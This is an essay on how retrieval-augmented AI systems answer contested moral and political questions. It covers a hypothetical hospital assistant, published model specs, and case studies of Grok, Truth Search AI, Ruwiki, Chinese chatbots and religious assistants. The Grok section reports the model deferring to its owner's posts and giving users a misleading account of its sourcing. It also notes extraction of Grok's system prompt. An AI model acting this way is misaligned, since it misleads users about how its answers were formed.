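# Answering contested moral questions from a retrieved corpus: whose judgement the answer reflects and who is accountable for it

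## Contested questions and the ways a system can answer them

People ask AI systems moral and political questions, some of which are contested. A question is contested when informed people disagree about it and no accepted method settles the matter, such as whether assisted dying is ever permissible. A company that runs an AI system can leave such a question to the model, or it can choose a collection of texts for the system to search and have the model answer from the results. In the second case, the answer depends on whoever wrote the texts, whoever chose them and whoever built the search, as well as on the company that trained the model.

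Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives some idea of how often such topics come up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes following the news and dealing with government services. People asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. On elections, at least, people seem to want information to help them decide far more often than they want to be told how to vote. Because the figures come from a general-purpose app, they are a poor guide to what patients might ask in a hospital.

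### The hospital's assistant

Suppose a hospital group runs an assistant for patients and their families, and a patient asks it whether assisted dying is ever permissible. (The term covers a doctor giving a patient the means to end their life and, in some countries, a doctor administering the drug.) Four organisations shape the reply. A publisher wrote the corpus, which is the collection of medical ethics texts that the assistant can search. The hospital group is the operator, because it runs the assistant and chose the corpus. A search vendor's software ranks the texts against the patient's question. A laboratory, the model developer, built the language model that writes the answer from the few texts that rank highest.

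The case is invented, but broadly similar products exist. In November 2026 OpenAI began offering outside businesses versions of its models configured for healthcare. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, these models can search a dedicated healthcare index when web search is on, and they help businesses build applications that find, compare and summarise medical evidence with citations. OpenAI appears to supply both the index and the model, so one company would fill roles that are separate in the hospital example. An index of clinical studies may hold good data on how people die, but that data would not settle this patient's question of whether a doctor may help them to die.

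### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the system picks a likely word or fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a large set of numbers that the developer adjusts by training the model, first on an enormous body of text and then on examples and ratings that show what kind of answer the developer wants. An unaided model has only these weights, the user's question and any instructions the operator has placed before the question.

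Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a search before a language model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 research seminar, divides the process into two phases. In the retrieval phase, a search system finds documents relevant to the user's prompt. In the generation phase, a language model synthesises an answer from them and may link to the sources. The search is usually meant to keep the model's statements accurate, but it also changes what the reader gets. Older search engines returned a list of links and left the reader to compare the sources, whereas a RAG system returns a single text with references, after most of the comparing has been done.

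A retrieval system prepares its texts before anyone asks a question. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an indexing stage in which software takes in documents of various formats, cuts them into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The hospital's system would do this once for every chunk of the publisher's texts and store the results in a database. When the patient's question arrives, the same software converts it into an embedding too. The retriever then scores the chunks by comparing their embeddings with the question's, and picks the few that the model will receive.

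A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding **q** and a chunk with embedding **d**, each *n* numbers long, it is

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction counts, and the result runs from −1 to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the question is at (3, 4), a chunk at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while a chunk at (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.6 and ranks lower. A high score means that the question and chunk are similar in the features the embedding software learned to encode, mostly subject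 matter. An essay for assisted dying and an essay against it can both score well, because the scores don't measure which essay is right.

The retriever sorts the chunks by score and keeps the top *k*, a number that the system's builder sets. The system places those passages in the prompt next to the question. Write *q* for the text of the question, *d*₁ to *d*ₖ for the passages, *y* for an answer of *T* fragments and *θ* for the model's weights. The probability that the model writes *y* is then

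$$P(y\mid q,d_1,\dots,d_k;\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},q,d_1,\dots,d_k;\theta)$$

A model produces an unaided answer the same way, but without the retrieved passages. It uses its weights in both cases, so the passages add to what it learned in training and do not replace it. Ni and colleagues also mention variants that search a network of linked facts instead of embeddings, and others that train the model further on the retrieved material instead of placing it in the prompt.

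### Disputes about facts, values and words

How much a corpus can help with a contested question depends on what people disagree about. Some disputes are about facts, such as whether legalising assisted dying changes a country's overall suicide rate. Researchers disagree about this because few countries have long records and it is unclear which ones make a fair comparison. Better data could in principle settle the dispute. Until then, a corpus can be misleading simply because it is old or lacks a relevant study.

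Other disputes concern values. Two people may agree on every medical and legal fact about a dying patient and still disagree about whether the patient may ask a doctor to end their life. Further study would not resolve their disagreement, because one puts the patient's choice first and the other holds that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person.

Many of the questions that reach a hospital probably mix facts and values. For example, whether the law should allow assisted dying for people whose only illness is psychiatric depends partly on whether psychiatrists can predict who will recover, and partly on how much risk of a wrong prediction one accepts for the sake of the patient's choice. A system that treats such a question as purely factual will present a value judgement as if it followed from the evidence.

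The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a further source of disagreement in his 1956 paper *Essentially Contested Concepts*. He argued that some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, attract genuine disputes about their proper use that no argument can end. Under his conditions, applying such a concept credits something with value. That thing is internally complex, and people describe it differently because they rank its parts differently. The concept's use stays open to revision as circumstances change, and each party knows that others contest its use and defends its own against theirs. To separate these disputes from confusion, Gallie also required that the parties trace their uses to an exemplar whose authority they all acknowledge, and that their competition plausibly sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved.

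Dignity, a word that both sides of the assisted-dying debate rely on, fits much of this account. Supporters tend to mean control over one's own death and freedom from degrading suffering, while opponents tend to mean a worth that no illness can reduce. The exemplar condition fits less well, since it is hard to name an original use that both sides defer to. A critic could also reply that the parties have one word for two ideas and should use two words, but they would still disagree about which idea should guide the doctor. If the hospital's assistant relies on a glossary entry in the publisher's texts that defines dignity as control over one's death, much of the question is settled before any argument starts, and most readers would take the definition as neutral.

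### Five ways to answer

An operator's simplest option is to let the model answer from its default stance, the one it takes when it receives no passages. That stance comes from the training text, the ratings and the developer's rules, and outsiders will struggle to tell which of these produced it. A more capable model does not remove the difficulty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in a field such as mathematics, where success has an objective test, but that it does not determine which trade-offs to make in ethics, where there may be "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

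The operator can instead have the assistant refuse, and perhaps refer the patient to a doctor or chaplain. A hospital might have good reason to do this, since a patient who asks about assisted dying may be in distress and need to talk to a person. But in the October 2025 version of its rules for models, OpenAI (2025) called refusing to discuss a polarising topic a form of agenda that implicitly endorses the status quo. Where assisted dying is legal, a patient who gets no answer may also miss an option the law provides.

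A third possibility is to describe the positions and leave the verdict to the patient. This needs a standard of fairness, and *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes one that researchers could test on people. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. OpenAI's 2025 rules instead gave each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. The two standards can conflict. If four in five people in a country back assisted dying, a proportional answer might give opponents a fifth of the space, and many opponents would then say that it treats their view unfairly. A weakness of Stray's test is that someone must first decide what the sides are. A survey of supporters and opponents has no obvious place for people who accept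 assisted dying for terminal illness but reject it for psychiatric illness.

An operator can also write down principles for the model to apply, for example that doctors should respect the decisions of patients who have the capacity to make them, and that doctors should not intentionally cause death. Anyone can read and criticise such a list. But these two principles conflict in the case the patient is asking about, so the model has to weigh them, and its default stance again affects the answer.

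Finally, the assistant can answer from a corpus. Its passages can include what a short list of principles leaves out, such as worked cases and the reasoning behind a conclusion, and the patient can follow a citation back to its source. But choosing a corpus is itself a value judgement, and the patient never sees the texts the operator did not choose.

Operators can combine these options. They could include essays from several sides in the corpus, so that the model can describe each position in its defenders' own terms, and write a principle that requires it to do so.

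### The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic

Model developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and these set the defaults for the hospital's assistant when the hospital gives no instructions. The latest version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Objectivity remains a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user or developer who wants a one-sided answer must ask for it explicitly, and the model must not pick a side by guessing what would please them. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean businesses that build products on its models, so the hospital group would count as one.

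The October 2025 version gave more detail, and its example of a moral question was "Should euthanasia be legal?" The model was generally to take no side and to give background, such as the relevant laws and social norms and how views differ between cultures. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental human rights violations. If a user asked whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal, the model was to state clearly that these are wrong. OpenAI has since replaced that version and adjusted some defaults. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the changes, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so a large shift on euthanasia seems unlikely.

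The developer's own moral judgement is easiest to see in the exception. Someone at OpenAI had to decide that slavery is a closed question and euthanasia an open one. Most people would probably accept both decisions, but a religious body that regards euthanasia as a violation of the right to life would dispute that it is an open question.

OpenAI holds its own products to a stricter standard than its customers' products. It has committed never to use system messages, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. It lists this commitment among its "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports as unchanged in October 2026. By contrast, in one example from the 2025 rules, an outside business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model is supposed to comply. OpenAI acknowledged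 there that the user may not know about the instruction.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the company's final authority on how it wants its general-access models to behave. Under it, Claude should by default be professionally reticent about its own opinions on hot-button issues, though it may discuss the arguments. The January 2026 text allowed operators to change such defaults within limits. The approach continues an earlier aim of "political even-handedness", which Fortune (2025) described as giving competing viewpoints equal depth and engagement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's document, which consists of rules of action, with Anthropic's, which emphasises character and virtue. Both lead to much the same default for the patient's question. Outsiders can probably check compliance with a rule more easily, because they can compare the answer with the rule's wording.

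Anthropic also uses the constitution at several stages of training, including to produce synthetic training data. Written principles therefore help form the default stance, so an operator who tries to avoid one still has to deal with the other. However, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic makes a similar concession about Claude.

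Explicit instructions override these defaults, but a corpus is not an instruction. Suppose the hospital gives the model no viewpoint to adopt, but every text it has chosen opposes assisted dying. OpenAI's 2025 rules listed "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways a model might steer a user, and a model that followed those rules strictly would supply the missing views from its training. But if the hospital also tells the model to answer only from the retrieved passages, which is a common and sensible-looking instruction, a model that obeys can give the patient only the view against assisted dying, even though the instruction mentions no viewpoint.

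## Sources chosen by an owner, a state or a religious body

Companies, governments and religious organisations already run AI services whose sources favour one side, as the hospital's would if every text it chose opposed assisted dying. In some services, a person or an office chose the sources in advance. In others, the model writes its own search queries while answering, so its sources can become one-sided without anyone ordering it.

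### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4, a model that works through a question in steps before it answers and can search the web and X, the social network Musk also owns, as it does so. Users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinion first on some controversial questions.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The summary of Grok's reasoning, which users can open, included a statement that it had no personal opinions. It also showed that Grok had searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

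The data scientist Jeremy Howard, who first documented the behaviour, had asked the same question. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in his result referred to Musk's views. TechCrunch then found the same pattern on several other controversial topics. Howard's count comes from one question, and it measures what Grok looked at, not whether Grok would have answered differently without Musk's posts.

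Grok did not always consult Musk, and its answer could change from one run to the next. Willison describes another user's run in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements on the conflict, went through 40 web pages and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of "you", Grok ran five searches and, despite the demand for a single word, produced a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. The table's last column, headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality", gave Grok's own verdict on each point, which no source had supplied.

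The news agency AFP also tested Grok. *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that most questions produced no reference to Musk. But when reporters asked whether humans should colonise Mars, Grok began with Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main response. When they asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it studied the polls and then found that Musk's recent posts did not mention the race. It then noted that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage might conflict with "Elon's vision".

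xAI had already written an instruction against one-sided sourcing. Grok's system prompt told it that, for a controversial query that needed a search, it should look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" and should assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. (In February 2025 an earlier version of Grok had briefly run under an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, as Fortune (2025) reported.) Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk.

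The instruction probably failed because Grok treated "whom do you support" as a question about itself. A range of news sources can't answer that, but a statement by Grok or its owner might. In the run that ended with "Palestine", the guideline on diverse sources appeared in Grok's reasoning, but Grok then searched for its own past remarks.

xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thinks, the company wrote, the model reasons that an AI has no opinion, but it knows that xAI built it and so searches for what xAI or Musk might have said, in order to align itself with the company. Willison had guessed much the same four days earlier and thought that the behaviour was probably unintended. The explanation fits the reasoning summaries, though xAI had an obvious interest in calling the problem an accident. Outsiders also had little to check it against. As Nolan reported in *Elon Musk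 released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), the company had published no system card, the document in which most leading developers describe how they tested a new model.

xAI did not warn users about any of this. Someone who opened the reasoning summary could see the searches, but someone who simply asked Grok could come away with the wrong idea. When AFP asked whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk, Grok denied it and described looking up his posts as "not a default or mandated step". As far as the system prompt goes, that was true. It was no help to a user who wanted to know whether Musk's posts had influenced an answer.

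### What xAI's fix changed

xAI dealt with the problem by rewriting the instructions. A new line required that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also found a second change, which xAI had made because of a different failure. Grok has no surname, and when users asked for one it had searched the web and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". For questions about its identity, behaviour or preferences, xAI now told Grok to distrust outside sources, to avoid searching and to "trust your own knowledge and values".

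"Whom do you support?" is a question about preferences, so if Grok follows the new instruction, it answers from its default stance without running a search. The fix removed Musk's posts from the process and returned the judgement to the model. Calling that judgement "independent" overstates it, because xAI chose the training data and wrote the instructions.

The New York Times tested how much those instructions matter. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, which lets other software use the model. Reporters repeated the questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government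 and the economy. The prompts had limits, however, as about a third of the answers had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (New York Times, quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

One of the Times's examples is the question of whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". By 6 July xAI had instructed it to give "politically incorrect" answers, and its answer was that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents. xAI also sold businesses a version without these editorial instructions, and that version's answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. At least part of the public Grok's default stance therefore came from a few sentences that xAI could change within days.

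In October 2026 the research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 which candidate to vote for in each of 479 US elections. With search on, Grok chose the Republican in about 92% of the answers that named a major-party candidate (林, *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 2026). In a smaller test with search off, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 races (Begeek, *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk*, 2026). Convovo's question named no sources, but Grok cited a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

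It is hard to tell who is responsible for that selection. The researchers found that a request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or word fragments) that they could neither see nor remove. These may be hidden instructions from xAI, which could explain the preference for conservative sites, but the preference could also come from training or from how the search tool ranks its results. Convovo tested the API and told the model to give a single name without hedging. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, so an ordinary user would not normally have seen these recommendations.

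### Truth Search AI

An operator can restrict a tool's sources in advance. Trump Media & Technology Group, whose largest shareholder is Donald Trump, runs the social network Truth Social. In August 2025 it added a question-answering tool called Truth Search AI. The tool uses technology from Perplexity, an AI search company that sells other businesses access to its system and lets them limit the websites it searches. As with the hospital, one company supplies the search and another can decide what it covers.

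Axios put the same seven questions to Truth Social's Perplexity search tool and to Perplexity's own public site at about the same time. The questions included what happened on 6 January 2021, whether Trump lost the 2020 election and whether a new comedy film was good. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* reports that FoxNews.com was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven answers on Truth Social. The other sources there were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Perplexity's public site cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others. The two sets of sources did not overlap, but most of the answers were similar.

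Reporters elsewhere found the same combination of conservative sources and answers unfavourable to Trump. Weatherbed, in *Truth Social’s new AI search engine basically just pushes Fox News*, asked whether Trump's tariffs were improving the economy. All five links in the reply went to Fox Business, but the answer was that the tariffs had not improved the US economy overall and were associated with a net negative effect. Harwell (2025), in *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, got answers that the 2020 election was not stolen and that the Trump family's cryptocurrency investments posed a potential conflict of interest. The Bulwark also tested the tool, according to Mediaite's *Truth Social’s New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs*, and got the answer that American businesses and consumers bear most of the cost of tariffs.

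Not every answer went against Trump. Weatherbed also mentions that 404 Media tested the tool by asking whether Trump was in the Epstein files, the records of the investigations into the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The tool quickly dismissed the idea that Trump was criminally implicated.

One possible explanation for why a corpus of conservative outlets produced so many unwelcome answers is that these outlets also report news. A Fox article can criticise Trump's opponents and still record who won an election. When Harwell asked for the best president, the tool replied that Barack Obama had the highest favourability of any living president, citing a Fox News article about opinion polls. Alternatively, the model may have relied on what it had learned in training and attached whatever links the search returned. The journalists' tests can't show which explanation is right, because nobody outside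 the companies could see which passages the model had received.

Most of the questions were also about facts, or close to it, so the tests provide much less evidence about disputes over values. Asking whether abortion should be legal would have revealed more, because no archive of news reports can settle that question and little would stop a reply based on one side's opinion columns from taking that side.

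Journalists had to infer the restriction from the citations because nobody would confirm it. Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, said the system would be accurate to whatever sources Truth Social limited it to, but said of those limits, "We have no visibility or control over that" (Bellan, 2025, *Truth Social's AI search is powered by Perplexity*). Dwyer first told Harwell that Truth Social had used the feature for limiting sources, and later said only that it probably had. Trump Media did not reply to Axios, and its spokeswoman answered Harwell by attacking the Washington Post's reporters as partisan. The inference is still strong, because all seven answers drew on a handful of conservative outlets, and the same technology without Truth Social's settings used none of them. The pattern also seems to have lasted, though the evidence is a single query. When a Columbia Journalism Review reporter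 asked the tool for the latest news on the Iran war, all ten sources it cited were from Fox News (*Going Nuclear*, 2026).

Trump Media's launch announcement advertised "transparent citations" and did not mention any restriction on sources. The citations revealed the restriction mainly to journalists who thought to run the same questions elsewhere. A user who sees five links to Fox Business can tell where the answer came from, but not whether the tool ranked other outlets lower or never searched them.

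David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, told Harwell that the tool's answers showed a limit to rewriting the past. He argued that people in power can insist that what was true yesterday is no longer true, but they cannot change what people said in earlier years if an archive has kept it.

### Russia's Ruwiki

An operator that can edit the archive does not face Karpf's limit. Ruwiki is a Russian online encyclopaedia that started in 2023 as a copy of Russian-language Wikipedia, without the content that did not meet Russian censorship standards. In October 2024 it added an AI assistant. According to Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025), YandexGPT, a language model from the Russian technology company Yandex, writes a response based on Ruwiki's articles and links to the ones it used. This is retrieval-augmented generation from a state-approved corpus. By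 the time Meduza published *Grokipedia vs. Ruwiki* (2025), the assistant had become the main way into the site, and the homepage consisted of a text box under the question "What do you want to learn?"

Meduza is an independent Russian news outlet that Russia has outlawed, so it is not a neutral observer. But much of its evidence is the wording of Ruwiki's articles, which readers can look up. The article on the war in Ukraine opens by defining it as "an indirect military confrontation between Russia and the United States and NATO". The article on Alexey Navalny, the late opposition leader, calls his poisoning in 2020 "supposed". The criticism section of the article on Vladimir Putin consists largely of compliments from foreign politicians.

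Ruwiki's director, Vladimir Medeyko, used to head the Russian non-profit that supported Wikipedia. He explained the principle behind Ruwiki's editing to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024): "Ruwiki is a Russian organisation, and Russia has its own laws." The newspaper reports that editors regularly remove criticism of the government, accounts of torture in prisons and references to "foreign agents", a legal label that Russia applies to its critics. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, cites a report that links Ruwiki's funding to Yury Kovalchuk, a media owner and ally of Putin, and puts the investment at about two billion roubles ($22 million).

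A Russian who follows the news could therefore find out what kind of encyclopaedia Ruwiki is. In June 2025, however, the state's online services portal advertised it in a mass email that promised "precise answers" from its built-in neural network, and the message that Meduza reproduces did not mention that editors had removed anything. Most of Ruwiki's articles on non-political subjects are copied word for word from Wikipedia, so a user who asks the assistant about chemistry or geography will probably get good answers and may then trust it about the war.

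Access to the censored articles seems to have led the model to answer more questions. A year earlier, Meduza had found that YandexGPT avoided awkward questions by asking to change the subject. With Ruwiki's texts to draw on, it answered questions about what Putin could be praised or criticised for, although its replies were vague. It probably answered because Ruwiki's editors had already approved the text it was repeating. A search for criticism of Putin would also tend to rank that complimentary section highly, which may be why the replies were vague. An operator who is nervous about a contested subject can have the model refuse to answer, but an operator with a controlled corpus can also let it answer.

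The control is incomplete. Ruwiki's editors seem unable to keep up with its more than two million entries. Meduza found that the assistant still recommended VPN services, which hide a user's location, and explained how to get around Russia's website blocks, though it warned that this might be illegal.

*The Blue Footnote Illusion* (IBTimes UK, November 2026), a promotional piece that the site labels as contributor content, presented Ruwiki's closed, editor-checked collection as a way to make AI answers verifiable. The claim is right in a narrow sense, because a user can follow the link and confirm that the answer matches the article. But an answer that repeats Ruwiki's definition of the war would also pass this check, because the distortion is in the article itself.

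### State-approved texts in China

China's internet regulator made a similar argument in 2024, when a research institute under its control built a language model around Xi Jinping Thought, the official political philosophy of China's president. Zhuang, in *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought*, reports that the rest of the core content was selected material on cyberspace that matched the government's position. The model was still in internal testing and closed to the public. The regulator argued that the "professionalism and authority of the corpus" ensured the quality of its output. "Corpus" may have meant training text here, in which case the model may not have retrieved anything. Either way, the regulator treated a text's official standing as a reason to trust answers based on it. A hospital that relied on a respected publisher would be making a milder version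 of the same argument.

Chinese guidelines for government departments now recommend retrieval-augmented generation by name. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, encourage departments to combine regional, departmental and sector knowledge bases and use them to answer enquiries from the public. If someone asks which form they need to register a business, the department's own documents are the right source, and a government anywhere might build the same tool. But if a citizen asks whether a policy is fair, those documents will mostly contain the department's side. The guidelines also take Xi Jinping Thought as their overall guide and urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as the levels above them, so one office's choice of texts could reach a great many people.

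A different rule, an interim regulation from 2023, covers commercial chatbots. According to Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the regulation bans content that could incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image, and requires companies to uphold socialist values. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek (version V3), Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. All three kept close to the government's position, and questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same results as questions in Chinese.

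Asked to compare Chinese democracy with Western systems, DeepSeek, Qwen and Ernie all praised China's as superior. Of the three, DeepSeek refused to answer most often. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, "baseless speculation", and Ernie attributed such reports to forces hostile to China. When the testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, it began to write one, but the whole text disappeared as soon as it reached the name of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the peace prize in 2010.

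Many replies were nearly identical each time, so the testers suspected that they came from an official database. If so, the chatbots were retrieving approved text. But training on approved text could have the same effect, and an answer that disappears halfway through a name suggests a filter on the output. DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer questions about their data sources. Readers can compare a Ruwiki article with the Wikipedia article it came from, but users of these chatbots have no list of sources to inspect. The regulation also lets the Chinese government hold companies accountable for the result while leaving them to choose the texts, training data and filters.

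### Religious services

People who use a religious service may want one-sided sources. Someone who asks a Catholic assistant about assisted dying probably wants to know what the Church teaches, and will not feel deceived if the answer comes from Church documents. But when believers disagree, whoever builds the corpus has to decide whose version of the religion it contains.

Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches and ministries, leaves much of the choice of sources to its customers. A ministry that builds an assistant on Gloo's platform names a publisher, and the platform retrieves passages from that publisher's texts. Gloo's guide for developers, *Building Trustworthy Grounded Applications*, says that "the platform decides *what content reaches the model*", while the application controls what reaches the user. The platform also has a "tradition" setting, which presumably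 determines the branch of Christianity an answer should follow.

This design deals with disagreement by giving each side a separate assistant. Christians, for example, disagree about assisted dying. The Catholic Church condemns it, while the United Church of Canada, a large Protestant church, has said that it is not opposed in principle to Canada's law allowing it. If each church built an assistant from its own texts, members of both would get clear answers, but the assistants might not mention that other Christians think differently. Gloo recommends instructing an assistant to answer only from the retrieved passages, as the hospital might also do. An assistant following that instruction could mention the other view only if that view appeared in its church's own texts.

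Gloo's safeguards are mainly about accuracy. Gloo tells customers to check that every quotation and title in an answer appears in a retrieved source, and to have the assistant decline if one doesn't. It also tells them to check a flag that shows whether the search found anything. When the search finds nothing, the platform still returns a fluent answer based entirely on the model's training, and the flag is the only sign of this. The guide's running example is a fictional ministry for digital art with five documents. If someone asked that ministry's assistant about assisted dying, the search would probably find nothing. If the ministry had ignored the flag, the user would then receive the default stance of a commercial language model under the ministry's name.

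According to the guide, when a user objects to an answer, the application should recheck it against the passages it originally retrieved, correct it if they do not support it, and otherwise stand by it. This is sensible if the dispute is about whether a theologian said a certain sentence, but it works less well for doctrine. A Protestant who objects to a Catholic reading of a Bible verse may have good reasons, but the recheck would only show that the Catholic texts support that reading.

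The Catholic Church has a process for deciding what counts as its teaching, which the builder of a Catholic corpus can use to decide what to include. Magisterium AI, a service that the technology company Longbeard launched in 2023, is built around official Church documents and cites them in its answers. Such documents agree on assisted dying. Pope John Paul II, for example, condemned euthanasia in his 1995 encyclical *Evangelium Vitae*. But some Catholics disagree with the official position. In the same year, the Catholic priest and theologian Hans Küng published a defence of a person's right to decide about their own death. A corpus of official documents would leave out Küng's view, except perhaps as an error to reject, so it would give a fair account of what the Church teaches but a poor one of what Catholics believe.

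Official teaching also changes, and a search engine may not distinguish current teaching from old. Until 2018 the Catholic catechism, the Church's summary of its doctrine, accepted the death penalty in rare cases. Pope Francis then revised it to call the death penalty inadmissible. The older and newer passages use many of the same words, so the search engine will probably score them about equally. The builder therefore has to remove superseded texts or label each passage with its date and authority.

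Sunni Islam, the largest branch of the religion, has no single office that could settle such disputes. It has four main schools of law, whose scholars have long accepted that they can reach different rulings on the same question. Ansari's developers designed the Islamic assistant to search the Quran, collections of hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did) and a large encyclopaedia of Islamic law from Kuwait. The encyclopaedia sets out the positions of the different schools, so the corpus includes disagreements among Sunni jurists. Shia Muslims, who follow their own jurists and rely on other hadith collections, would find much less of their tradition in the encyclopaedia.

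Muslim jurists broadly agree that a doctor may not end a patient's life, so the hospital patient's question would not show how well such a corpus handles disagreement. They differ more over when doctors may withdraw life support. The encyclopaedia might report several rulings on such a question, but if the highest-ranked passages all come from its discussion of one school, the user could mistake that school's ruling for the view of Islam as a whole.

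## Sources built from many people's judgements

An operator who does not want one owner, ministry or church to decide the answers can build a corpus from many people's judgements. Researchers have tried this with survey answers, short moral rules and past decisions. The judgements come from groups ranging from 97,000 survey respondents to the moderators of a single online forum. Language models wrote much of the text that the systems retrieve.

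Researchers usually report how accurate such a system is. For a contested question, they take the answer that some person or group gave and treat it as the ground truth, the answer that counts as correct for scoring. If *y*ᵢ is the recorded answer to the *i*-th of *N* questions and *ŷ*ᵢ is the system's answer, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i]$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A score of 70% means that the system agreed with those people on seven questions out of ten. It does not show that they were right, or that their agreement gives a verdict any authority.

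### Survey answers from people like the user

*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and ethics. The data came from the 2017–2022 wave, which had 97,221 respondents. A language model summarised each respondent's answers in two paragraphs, one about the person's values and the other about their age, sex, country, education and other circumstances.

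To answer for a new person, the system turns a paragraph about that person's circumstances into an embedding and finds the 100 respondents whose paragraphs are closest. A second model, called a reranker, compares each of the 100 with the new person more carefully and keeps the three best matches. The answering model then receives those three respondents' values and an instruction to answer as the new person would. The wording of the question does not affect which respondents are chosen.

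The hospital's assistant would therefore need to know the patient's age, religion, education and social class. The survey covers the patient's subject by asking respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how far euthanasia can be justified. But a one-paragraph summary of a respondent's values might leave that answer out.

Seo and his co-authors tested the method by predicting real people's answers in six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. They reduced every answer to "agree" or "disagree" by splitting its scale at the midpoint, so a 6 on a ten-point scale counts the same as a 10, and a neutral 3 on a five-point scale counts as disagreement.

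With GPT-4o mini as the answering model, ValuesRAG's average accuracy was about 62%. The same model scored 50% when it received only the question, and 58% when it also received the person's circumstances and answered as that person. So most of the improvement came from telling the model who the person was, and the values of similar people added about four points. Random guessing between the two possible answers would score 50% on average. ValuesRAG did best on the American survey (78%) and worst on the Latin American one (50%).

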